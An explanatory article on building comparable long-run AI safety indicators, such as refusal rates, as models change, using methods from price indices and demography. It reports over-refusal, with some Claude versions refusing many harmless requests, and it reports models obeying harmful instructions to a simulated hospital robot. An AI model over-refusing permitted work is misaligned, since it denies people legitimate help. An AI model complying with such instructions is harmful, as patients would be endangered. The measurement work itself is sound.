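# Comparable long-run indicators of AI safety behaviour when the models keep changing

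## What is a long-run indicator of AI safety behaviour, and why is it hard to keep comparable?

A long-run indicator of AI safety behaviour is a number that an organisation publishes repeatedly, over months or years, to track how AI models respond to safety tests. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The indicator usually measures how often a model refuses to help with harmful requests.

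Such numbers tend to appear on a safety dashboard, which is a web page or regular report. Its operators typically choose some models (the model set) and some test questions or tasks (the prompt set), and give every prompt to every model. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels each response, for instance as a refusal or an answer. The operators average the labels into a score for each model, and often average those scores into one figure for the period.

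Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page gives one period's results for 26 models on 300 prompts. Half of the prompts are toxic requests that a model ought to refuse, and half are harmless requests that sound alarming. A program looks for stock refusal phrases in each response, and a model earns a point for every toxic request it refuses and every harmless one it answers. A preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has the highest score, 0.92, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 is tied for the lowest, 0.50. These scores are hard to compare with the next period's, because by then some of the 26 models no longer exist, new ones have arrived, and the operators may well have found better prompts or a better grader.

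Most people who would use such an indicator care more about the trend than about any single reading. A regulator wants to know whether the models on sale are getting safer. An indicator that rises only because a few badly behaved models dropped out of the test is worse than none, because someone may take the rise as proof that a rule worked. Buyers have a narrower worry, such as whether a successor model refuses more than the one they have to replace. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that this matters to a laboratory with an automated biology pipeline, where a refusal at any step stops the work altogether. Researchers need their comparisons to stay valid after publication. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a dated version of a model so that its behaviour would not change after results were published.

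### Refusing, and refusing the right things

A refusal rate is the share of prompts in a stated set that a model declines to answer. Most of the weight falls on "in a stated set", because declining a harmful request is what the designers wanted and declining a harmless one, known as over-refusal, is a fault. Suppose an operator puts 100 prompts of each kind to one model:

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
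|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones. Pooling them gives 110 refusals out of 200, or 55%, which doesn't describe anything very useful. With 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones the same model, behaving in exactly the same way, would come out at 72.5%. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, keeps the two kinds of prompt apart:

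J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one has a J of 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a J of 0, whether it refuses everything or nothing. (When a test has equal numbers of each, the share of correct responses is (1 + J)/2. So Claude 2.1's 0.50 in the Stanford table amounts to a J of zero, and the score alone leaves open whether the model refused nearly all of the prompts or hardly any.)

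The refusal rate and J can move in opposite directions. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts about protein design in sets of three. Each set gives the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, which on a dashboard would look like a model becoming more careful. Both versions already refused every prompt in the highest-risk group, but refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, so J, the difference between those two rates, fell from 0.671 to 0.234.

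J also depends on which harmful prompts are used, so it is hard to interpret without the prompt set. The highest-risk prompts in that test still read as legitimate research. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with 15 prompts that had no such justification, the J of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 0.132 to 0.922.

A model can also respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing, for example by correcting a false premise. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore used three labels (refusal, safe compliance, unsafe compliance) and measured harmful compliance directly, as the share of toxic prompts that drew unsafe content. Across 21 models, harmful compliance had almost no correlation with over-refusal (−0.03), so readers can infer almost nothing about a model's safety from how readily it refuses. One small model, Airavata, refused 40.7%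 of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of the toxic ones.

### Releases, snapshots and retirements

Operators usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the provider's computers. Each request names a model, but the name may be an alias that the provider can point to a different version. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes aliases for its older models that move to the newest version, typically within a week of a release. An operator who tests the same alias every month can therefore be testing a different model without changing any code.

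The remedy is a snapshot, a version of a model that its provider says will not change. The name often includes a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company's newer names carry no date but still each identify one fixed version. Only the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed. The same page warns that the machinery around them can change, including the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers. Silent changes of this kind complicate any attempt to follow one model over time. They matter especially for a refusal indicator because, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a refusal can come from a filter on the request, from the model's own words, or from a filter on what the model wrote.

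Then the provider retires the model (stops serving it), and requests to it fail. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, but may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has historically deprecated most models (announced their withdrawal) around a year after release. OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026.

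Model retirements quickly reduce the number of past models that researchers can retest. Anthropic has retired all four Claude models in the Stanford table, so nobody can send them new prompts through its API. It will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, after which nobody can rerun the Opus comparison through the API either. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the drawbacks of retirement. It has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make old models available again one day. Models with downloadable weights are easier to retest because anyone who kept a copy can still run it.

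### What can move the published number

It helps to write the dashboard's figure out in full. For period *t*, the average refusal rate is

$$R_t=\sum_{m\in M_t} w_{m,t}\;\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{p\in P_t} G_t\big(y_{m,p,t}(s_t)\big)$$

Here *M* is the model set and *w* is the weight of each model (one divided by the number of models, in a plain average). *P* is the set of *n* prompts. *y* is model *m*'s response to prompt *p* under test settings *s*, and the grader *G* scores it 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Everything with a subscript *t* can differ from one period to the next. So five things can change the number: the models' behaviour, the model set (with its weights), the prompts, the grader and the test settings, though someone looking at the chart will probably attribute any change to the models' behaviour.

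Changing the set of models can raise or lower a safety indicator. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases in which successors replaced older models. The newer GPT and Claude models gave fewer stock refusals than the ones they replaced, and the newer Qwen model gave more. Refusals also affect the study's harm scores, because its scale puts them in the lowest harm category, so a model can lower its score just by declining more often.

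The choice of grader can affect an indicator as much as the models do. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* compares a phrase-matching program with a judgement of the whole response. Phrase matching put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8% and that of Claude Opus 5 at 7.0%, while the judged rates were 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, whereas Opus 5 declines in a conversational way that the program misses. If a dashboard tracked just these two models and switched from phrase matching to judging the whole response, the average refusal rate would fall from 19.9% to 16.2% and the gap between the models would shrink from 26 points to 9, although no response had changed. Models used as graders can also disagree. The two that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed closely on over-refusal, but for Llama 3.1 8B one put harmful compliance at 0.11% and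 the other at 1.12%. Even under the same grader, the definition of a refusal can drift.

Some of the largest swings in results come from test settings, which are easy to overlook. One such setting is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Weidener and colleagues found that, on a subset of 36 of their prompts, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro was 0% with no system prompt and 86.7% with one that told it to refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% throughout.

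Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked what kind of change this is. They held the test questions fixed, varied the system prompt across 13 models, and separated how well a model tells harmful from harmless requests (d′) from how readily it refuses at all (c, where lower means readier). With *H* and *F* for the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and *z* for the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve,

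d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The average c, the threshold for refusing, was 0.302 under instructions to refuse and 0.553 under instructions to answer, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. The effects on d′, the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, were smaller and less consistent. The three leading commercial models faced only 28 to 30 prompts each, so the evidence on them is limited. For a model with d′ fixed at 2.3, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of harmful prompts from about 72% to 80% and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. J, the difference between these two rates, rises from 0.68 to 0.73, although the model has become no better at telling the prompts apart. J is a better summary than a raw refusal rate, but it still depends on the settings.

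The interface used to reach a model is also a setting that can affect the result. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that one model version refused to score a pseudo-scientific statement for reliability in all fifteen runs through one interface, but returned a score of 25 every time through the API. Operators can also lose control of a setting. Weidener and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature governs how much chance enters the wording of a response), but the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. For agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score also reflects the surrounding software, the environment and the computing budget.

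### The same problem in price statistics

Statistical offices have long faced a similar problem. A consumer price index is meant to track the prices households pay, so price collectors return to the same shops for the same list of goods, and the office weights each price change by how much households spend on that type of good. But shops keep changing what they sell. Suppose a £400 washing machine is replaced by a faster, quieter one at £500. The price has risen by 25% if the office ignores the improvement, and not at all if the improvement is worth the extra £100. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and the office has to estimate it before publishing the next index.

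A safety dashboard fits the same frame quite well:

| Consumer price index | Safety dashboard |
|---|---|
| Product variety | Model |
| Price | Measured rate, such as the refusal rate |
| Share of household spending | Share of usage |
| Shop drops a product | Provider retires a model |
| Replacement of different quality | Successor with different capabilities |

A plain average does not account for the usage row. If one model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and another 30%, the plain average is 60%. If the first handles nine tenths of all use, the usage-weighted average is 84%, which is closer to what the public encounters.

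The comparison with prices is imperfect. Unlike a price, a refusal rate cannot go above 100%, and it is less clear what "quality" should mean for a model than for a washing machine. More importantly, anyone can read a price off a label, but a refusal rate is defined only relative to the prompts used to measure it. A dashboard therefore has a changing list of prompts as well as a changing list of models, and price statistics offers less help with the prompts. Operators have good reasons to replace them. Published prompts can end up in training data, and a set that every new model refuses in full, as the Opus models did with the highest-risk prompts, cannot be used to measure further improvement.

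Examination boards are a closer comparison. They write new papers every year because candidates would learn the old ones, and then have to work out whether a lower average means weaker candidates or harder questions. They do this by equating, which relies on something that both years have in common. Suppose the average falls from 70 to 62, but the two groups of candidates do equally well on twenty questions that appear in both papers. Then the new paper is probably harder and the candidates are about as able as before. On a dashboard, the models correspond to the candidates and the prompts to the questions. Prompts kept from the old set can link the two periods, and so can an old model that is still available to take the new test. If an operator replaces every model and every prompt between one period and the next, no observation connects the two figures, and no formula can correct for that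 afterwards.

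## What does a trend in the average refusal rate mean when the models have changed?

A falling average refusal rate can mean that models refuse less often, or only that the dashboard now tests different models. Suppose an operator puts the same harmful prompts to three hosted services, which their providers update from time to time without changing the name. After the first period the provider of service A shuts it down, and a new service, D, comes onto the market:

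| Service | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | – | – |
| B | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| C | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| D | – | 40% | – |
| **Average** | **70%** | **56%** | **−14** |

The average drops by 14 points even though B and C both refuse more harmful requests than before. If an operator announced that AI services had become less careful, that would be true of the group but not of any service available in both periods.

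### Separating the survivors from the rest

Economists ran into the same difficulty with productivity. Average output per worker in an industry can rise because firms get better at what they do, or because the weak ones close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, worked out a way to separate these effects, and it carries over to a dashboard almost unchanged. Each period's average equals the average of the survivors (here B and C) plus an adjustment for everything else:

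$$R_1=S_1+x\,(X_1-S_1),\qquad R_2=S_2+e\,(E_2-S_2)$$

*S* is the survivors' average, *X* the average of the models about to leave and *E* the average of the new ones. The leavers hold a share *x* of the total weight in period 1, and the entrants hold a share *e* in period 2. Subtracting one line from the other gives

$$R_2-R_1=(S_2-S_1)+e\,(E_2-S_2)+x\,(S_1-X_1)$$

With equal weights, *x* and *e* are both one third, and the example works out as follows:

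- Survivors: 64 − 60 = +4
- Entry: ⅓ × (40 − 64) = −8
- Exit: ⅓ × (60 − 90) = −10

These add up to −14. With no arrivals or departures, the dashboard would have shown a rise of 4 points. Including D lowers the period 2 average from 64% to 56%. Without A, the period 1 average would have been 60% instead of 70%, so losing A accounts for a drop of 10 points.

The formula compares entrants and leavers with the survivors *of the same period*. Earlier methods compared every firm with one fixed reference level instead, and the choice of level changes the answer:

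| Reference level | Survivors | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +2.7 | +13.3 | −30.0 |
| Period 1 average (70%) | +2.7 | −10.0 | −6.7 |
| Mean of both averages (63%) | +2.7 | −7.7 | −9.0 |
| Survivors of the same period | +4.0 | −8.0 | −10.0 |

Every row sums to −14, allowing for rounding, so the totals don't show which is best. The zero row is clearly unreasonable, because it attributes a rise in the average to D, which refuses less than any other service. The problem with the two middle rows is less obvious. Suppose every service refuses 60% in period 1, and every service, including a newcomer, refuses 70% in period 2. Turnover has made no difference to the average. A method that uses the period 1 average as its reference would still attribute 3.3 of the 10 points to the newcomer, whereas the Melitz-Polanec formula attributes none.

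The error can get large over long periods. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing rose by about 50 points on a logarithmic scale between 1995 and 2000. When Melitz and Polanec compared new firms with the 1995 average, those firms appeared to have contributed 9.9 points of the rise, even though they were less productive in 2000 than the surviving firms. When they compared the new firms with the surviving firms instead, the contribution was −2.3 points.

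None of this identifies causes. If A's provider launched D to replace A, then the −8 and the −10 both come from one business decision, and A's customers saw a real fall in their refusal rate, from 90% to 40%, even though it counts as a composition effect.

It would also be a mistake to treat the survivor term as the real trend and the other two as noise. B and C could change only because their providers kept updating them. If the dashboard had tested snapshots, whose weights never change, the survivor term would have been close to zero in every period, and all progress or decline in safety would have come through entry and exit. Unlike a firm, a snapshot can't improve over time, so improvement happens when one model replaces another. Chain-linking has the same limit because it joins survivor terms into a long series.

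### Death rates and average prices

Demographers have a related formula, which is useful when an operator knows the mix of models but can't match them one by one. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa. Her problem was that two populations can have different death rates simply because one is older. For groups *k* with population shares *c* and rates *r*, she split the difference in two:

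$$R_2-R_1=\sum_k \frac{r_{k1}+r_{k2}}{2}\,(c_{k2}-c_{k1})+\sum_k \frac{c_{k1}+c_{k2}}{2}\,(r_{k2}-r_{k1})$$

The first sum is the composition effect, the difference that would arise if only the mix had changed, and the second is the rate effect, the difference if only the rates had changed. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies the same formula to changes between two dates, as a dashboard would.

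Kitagawa's formula needs a rate for every group in both periods, so it can't be applied to A and D individually. It does work for categories that appear in both periods. Suppose proprietary models go from refusing 75% of harmful prompts to 80%, and open-weight models (those that anyone can download) go from 25% to 30%. Meanwhile, the open-weight share of the model set grows from a half to three quarters. The average refusal rate falls from 50% to 42.5%. The rate effect is +5 percentage points and the composition effect is −12.5, which add up to the 7.5-point fall. A reader can calculate both effects from published rates and shares, without the individual responses. However, the open-weight group may contain entirely different models in period 2, so a positive rate effect doesn't show that any particular model improved.

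Such results are better reported in percentage points than as shares of the total change, because shares are misleading when the parts have opposite signs. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* reports that mortality at a maternity centre in Kazakhstan fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births between 2015 and 2025. Changes within birthweight groups lowered it by 8.01, and a changed mix of birthweights raised it by 0.45. The researchers had earlier attributed about 95% of the improvement to the change within groups, but they withdrew the statement because it rested on the absolute sizes of the two parts. In the dashboard example, exit would account for 71% of the fall, entry for 57% and the survivors for −29%.

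The Kazakh researchers also repeated their calculation with several years pooled at each end, and the composition effect changed sign, from +0.45 to −0.91. Two single years had been too little data to estimate it reliably. A dashboard with a dozen models probably has this problem at least as badly, and its operators could likewise pool several months at each end.

In price statistics, the counterpart of the plain average is the unit value, which is total spending divided by the number of items sold. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, use it as the natural definition of the price of a single product that sells at several prices within a month. It can mislead when people apply it to a mixture of products. Silver (2011), in *An Index Number Formula Problem*, gives an example in which good A costs 10 and good B costs 12 in both periods. Buyers take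 6 of each in the first period, then 8 of A and 4 of B in the second. The unit value falls from 11 to 10.67, or 3%, though neither price has changed.

Whether that 3% is an error depends on what A and B are. If they are the same product in two shops, buyers are paying less, and an index that showed no change would be wrong. If they are different products, buyers have switched to something cheaper and perhaps worse, and statisticians call the 3% unit-value bias.

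The bias can reverse the direction of a trend. *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index*, by Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues, covers sales of notebook computers in the United States from 2017 to 2020. The average selling price rose by 2.03% a year, but an index that followed the same computers from one quarter to the next fell by 6.62% a year. Shoppers were moving to more expensive machines, which added about 8.3 points a year to the average and outweighed the price cuts.

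Whether AI models are more like one product sold in several shops or like different products depends on the user. For someone who wants help with a harmful task and can get it from any of them, they are close to interchangeable, so the arrival of a permissive model is a real worsening. A hospital that has built its software around B can't easily switch, so D's refusal rate has little bearing on it. Silver points out that most goods lie somewhere between these two cases. He calls them "broadly comparable" and says neither standard formula suits them. He proposes averaging the two kinds of index after adjusting for quality, with weights that depend on how much the products' characteristics explain the differences in price. For AI, the analogous adjustment would be for capability, which has its own difficulties.

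### Four questions, four answers

Much of the confusion about trends comes from using one number for several purposes. There are at least four things that a person looking at the chart may want to know, and the example gives a different answer to each:

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do newer releases differ from older ones? | New and old models tested in the same period | D 40%, B and C 64%: −24 |
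| How do the models on offer differ from last year's? | Plain average of everything on offer in each period | 70% to 56%: −14 |
| What do users meet? | Averages weighted by usage | 76% to 49.6%: −26.4 |
| How has one service changed? | The same service in both periods | B +4, C +4 |

(The usage figures come from shares given below.) All four results are correct. A regulator deciding whether new models need closer inspection should look at the −24, and a company that has used B all along should look at the +4. The −14 describes the market as a list of products. It is perhaps the least useful of the four, but it is the one a simple dashboard produces.

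For a single service, the best evidence comes from giving each version the same prompts and comparing the answers one by one. Weidener and colleagues did this for three successive versions of Claude Opus. By majority vote over five attempts per prompt, versions 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on all 141 prompts. Version 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. Average refusal rates could not have shown that every change was towards refusal, because a net rise of 23 could also have come from 40 new refusals and 17 reversals.

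### Do newer releases behave better?

The largest comparison of old and new releases is *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated robot in a patient's hospital room. Each prompt described the room and eleven actions the robot could take, then gave one of 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 graded the responses, recording a violation if a response, including its planned actions, broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

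The average violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Among models released from January 2024 to April 2026, later releases generally had lower violation rates. The Spearman correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every release had fewer violations than all those before it. Violations fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT models, but less clearly for Gemini and Qwen.

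Some of that −0.612 correlation is probably a composition effect. The correlation was weaker within each group, at −0.403 for the 26 proprietary models and −0.463 for the 46 open-weight models. The proprietary models were much safer (a median violation rate of 23.7%, against 72.8%), and many were also newer. The Claude and Gemini models all date from 2025 or later, whereas Meta released its Llama 3 series during 2024. Pooling the models therefore mixes differences between old and new models with differences between proprietary and open-weight ones. The trend still appears when the groups are separated. In a regression on 45 open-weight models that controlled for size, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate 13 points lower.

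This is good evidence about how newer releases differ from older ones, because every model faced the same instructions and the same grader. But it is not a time series. Nakao and Takemoto chose the models, so each year's average describes their selection rather than the market, and each model counts once however many people use it. They could also test only the old models they could still run. For example, the oldest Claude models in the set are from the fourth generation, possibly because earlier ones had been retired, though the paper gives no reason. If providers tend to withdraw their least safe models first, the old models that remain will look better than old models really were, and the true improvement will be larger than the measured one.

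The finding also does not hold for every kind of prompt. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* compares older and newer models from four developers, using 726 prompts that professional testers wrote to provoke harmful answers. The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers *more* often than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral model gave them less often. The size of the change is uncertain. The paper's summary gives a rise of 8 points for GPT, but the rates it lists for GPT-4o (4% to 7%) and GPT-5 (26% to 27%) are about 20 points apart. The direction is the same with either figure, and it is the opposite of what Nakao and Takemoto found for the developers of GPT and Claude. The results may differ because plain orders to a robot and carefully crafted provocations test different things. The Claude comparison also starts a generation earlier, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

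Among the seven Claude models in the robot study, those with lower violation rates refused more harmless instructions (a correlation of −0.893), and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. This relationship did not hold across all 72 models. A downward trend in violations within one developer's models may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse instructions of any kind.

### Which models should count most?

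Applied to the example, four common ways of weighting the models all show a fall, but of very different sizes:

| Weighting | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each model | 70% | 56% | −14 |
| Equal for each developer | 75% | 52% | −23 |
| By usage | 76% | 49.6% | −26.4 |
| Worst model only | 50% | 40% | −10 |

The developer row assumes that one company makes A and D and another makes B and C.

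Weighting every model equally is easy to explain and needs no extra data, but it gives more influence to developers that release more models. Of the 72 models in the robot study, 17 belonged to the Llama family, with an average violation rate of 80.7%, and 7 to the Claude family, with 13.5%. Averaging just those 24 models gives 61.1%, while averaging the two family rates gives 47.1%. Both figures are correct, but a developer that releases a model in six sizes shouldn't count six times in a measure of how safe AI is unless there is some reason to want that.

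Weighting by developer deals with this, and some evidence suggests that the developer is a sensible unit. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them. For instance, over-refusal rose only from 6.62% to 8.61% between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while on another benchmark it ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across all 21 models. If that is typical, adding or dropping a developer will usually move an average more than a new release from a developer already in the set. The evidence isn't strong, however, because there were few generations to compare and the difference between families was not statistically significant. Nakao and Takemoto found that family made no further difference among open-weight models once they had allowed for size and release date, though they call this suggestive because they had only four families. A developer can also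 change its models' refusal behaviour between releases, as happened with Opus 4.7.

Grouping models by developer is also ambiguous. Google makes both Gemini, whose models averaged 28.0% violations, and Gemma, whose models averaged 64.4%, so an operator has to decide whether to count them as one developer or two. Weighting developers equally would also make one with a handful of customers count as much as OpenAI.

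The case for usage weights is old in price statistics. As Diewert and Shimizu recount, Keynes and others attacked price indices that treated every product's price change as equally important. The economist Henri Theil later justified weighting by spending by imagining that we draw a dollar of spending at random instead of a product, so that each product comes up in proportion to its share of spending. The equivalent on a dashboard is to draw a request at random instead of a model, which reflects what users encounter.

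Suppose A, B and C handle 50%, 30% and 20% of requests in period 1, and B, C and D handle 20%, 20% and 60% in period 2. The averages are then

0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 76%

0.2 × 74 + 0.2 × 54 + 0.6 × 40 = 49.6%

The fall of 26.4 points is nearly twice the fall in the plain average, because A was the most popular service before it closed and D became the most popular afterwards. The Melitz-Polanec formula gives +2 for the survivors, −14.4 for entry and −14 for exit. The survivors contribute only +2, although B and C each rose by 4, because some users moved from B to C, which refuses less. The formula splits this +2 into +4 from the rise in the services' refusal rates and −2 from the movement of users.

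Scoring only the worst model is useful when the concern is a person determined to get a harmful answer. That person can try every service and use whichever one answers, so the average refusal rate matters little. But one unsafe model can keep the minimum low for years while all the others improve, and the operator can change it at will by choosing which obscure models to include. The minimum also tends to fall by chance as more models are added. If every model truly refuses 70% of harmful prompts and the test has 100 of them, the lowest score will average about 65% among five models and about 61% among twenty, assuming their errors are independent. A dashboard that added models would therefore tend to show a decline even if no model had become less safe.

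### What people actually use

Usage weights are unreliable because the usage data are poor. Providers know how many requests each of their models receives, but outsiders mostly have to rely on proxies such as download counts, surveys and the traffic of companies that resell access to many models, each of which covers only some users. Download counts are an especially weak measure of use, since one downloaded copy may serve a million people and another may never run.

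An indicator about harmful requests should weight each model by its share of *harmful* requests. This may differ a lot from its share of all requests, because people who make harmful requests will tend to move to the models that answer them. If D received 60% of all requests in period 2 but 80% of the harmful ones, with B and C splitting the rest equally, the average refusal rate on harmful requests would be 44.8%, not 49.6%.

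An operator with poor usage data can still use usage weights by trying a range of plausible shares and checking whether the conclusion holds. With D's share anywhere between 40% and 80%, and the remainder split equally between B and C, the period 2 average lies between 44.8% and 54.4%. The period 1 shares are uncertain too, but A's share would have to be very small before the fall disappeared. If A had handled only 10% of requests and C the other 90%, the period 1 average would have been 54%. In a case like this, the operator can be fairly confident that the average fell, but not about how much, and can publish the range.

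Models that people have downloaded cause a more persistent problem. Use of a hosted model ends when its provider closes the service, but existing copies of an open-weight model keep running after its developer withdraws it. For example, a fourth model in period 2 might refuse 20% of harmful prompts and still handle a quarter of all requests after its developer withdraws it. A dashboard that drops the model at that point will report an average refusal rate of 49.6%, when the rate users encounter is 42.2%. The decomposition would even count the model's removal as an improvement.

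Such models may be most important where safety matters most. Nakao and Takemoto note that rules on patient data often make it hard for hospitals to send information to an outside provider, which pushes them towards open-weight models they can run themselves. Those models had a median violation rate of 72.8%. An average weighted by general public use could therefore look reassuring but be badly wrong for clinics.

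The version people use may also differ from the one on the dashboard, because many users fine-tune a downloaded model, or train it further for their own purpose. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medically fine-tuned models with their general-purpose originals and found fewer violations in only seven of the fine-tuned models. The UltraMedical models did better than their originals, while the Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM models did worse. An operator can't test every private variant, but has good reason to keep the original in a usage-weighted indicator until there is some sign that people have stopped using it.

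## Can the same model be followed over time, and what should replace it when it is retired?

The most direct way to stop arrivals and departures from moving an average is to leave them out. A matched-model comparison uses only the models that the operator tested in both periods, gives them the same prompts each time, and averages their changes:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{m\in K}\left(R_{m,2}-R_{m,1}\right)$$

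*K* is the set of models present in both periods, and *R* is each model's refusal rate. In the example with services A to D, *K* contains B and C, and the result is +4, the same as the survivor term.

It therefore has the same weakness as the survivor term when the models are snapshots. An operator who followed twenty snapshots in this way would publish a nearly flat line even if AI were becoming much safer or more dangerous.

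OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that labels text as harmful or harmless, flagged more items after a version change and then held steady. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent it the same 3,774 items. An older version, which the researchers dated to July 2024, had flagged 12 of them (0.3%). The newer version flagged 89 or 90 (2.4%) in each of nine complete rounds between 27 June and 1 September 2025.

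Chatbots are noisier than this filter because they usually choose each word partly at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that even without this randomness, a model's calculations vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the provider is processing at the same time. This matters most for borderline prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 60 prompts out of 100, always answers 30, and is equally likely to do either with the last 10. Its refusal rate averages 65%, but the difference between two months' rates has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the operator runs every prompt five times each month, the standard deviation falls to 1 point.

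*RADE* (2026) proposes a more sensitive measure, the share of prompts whose outcome differs between two versions. It picks up changes that cancel out in an average, but misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. It also needs a baseline, because outcomes can vary even when the model hasn't changed. In the example just given, about 5 prompts in 100 would change outcome from one month to the next with the same model. Real models also vary in this way. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that repeated runs of the same version gave different results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

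### What can change behind a fixed name

If a snapshot's score moves by more than chance allows, something other than the weights has probably changed, such as the grader, the test settings or something at the provider's end. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. Such a change could be a new safety filter or a new rule for routing requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt.

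Routing errors can have the same effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites errors that affected up to 16% of requests. If the intended model refused 80% of an operator's prompts, but 16% of the prompts went by mistake to a model that refused 40%, the measured refusal rate would fall by 6.4 points to 73.6%, although neither model had changed.

Outsiders can do little to rule this out. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, all of which offer versioned names. Five document a name that stays fixed to one snapshot, and two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety report. Eight keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them.

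Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (a model as served by one particular company) every hour for more than four months, using a response fingerprint, and found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, so public weights don't guarantee a stable service. The count is weak evidence about closed models, because the method needs the model's word probabilities and most endpoints don't return them. It also doesn't show whether any of the 37 changes affected refusals.

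Providers openly reserve the right to update the model behind an alias. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anyone who tested it monthly was following a service rather than a single model. A service is still worth following, and for most users it is more relevant than a snapshot.

Researchers have known for some time that services change in this way. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in the study mentioned above, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a 2026 test of ChatGPT-5, run twice through the same API name, two months apart. Between the two runs, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

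An operator can learn more by testing an alias and a snapshot from the same provider side by side:

| Alias | Snapshot | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Steady | The provider has pointed the alias to another version |
| Changes | Changes | Something common to both, such as the grader, a filter or the test settings |
| Steady | Changes | Chance, or a fault in how the provider serves that snapshot |

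The flat snapshot series is useful here in the way that a standard weight is useful to someone checking a set of scales.

### AI Watchman

AI Watchman, built by Dai and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to follow hosted models over time. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each topic they collected around ten Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't alter the test. Every two weeks the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and it tests DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. It also sends the same pages to a moderation endpoint every week.

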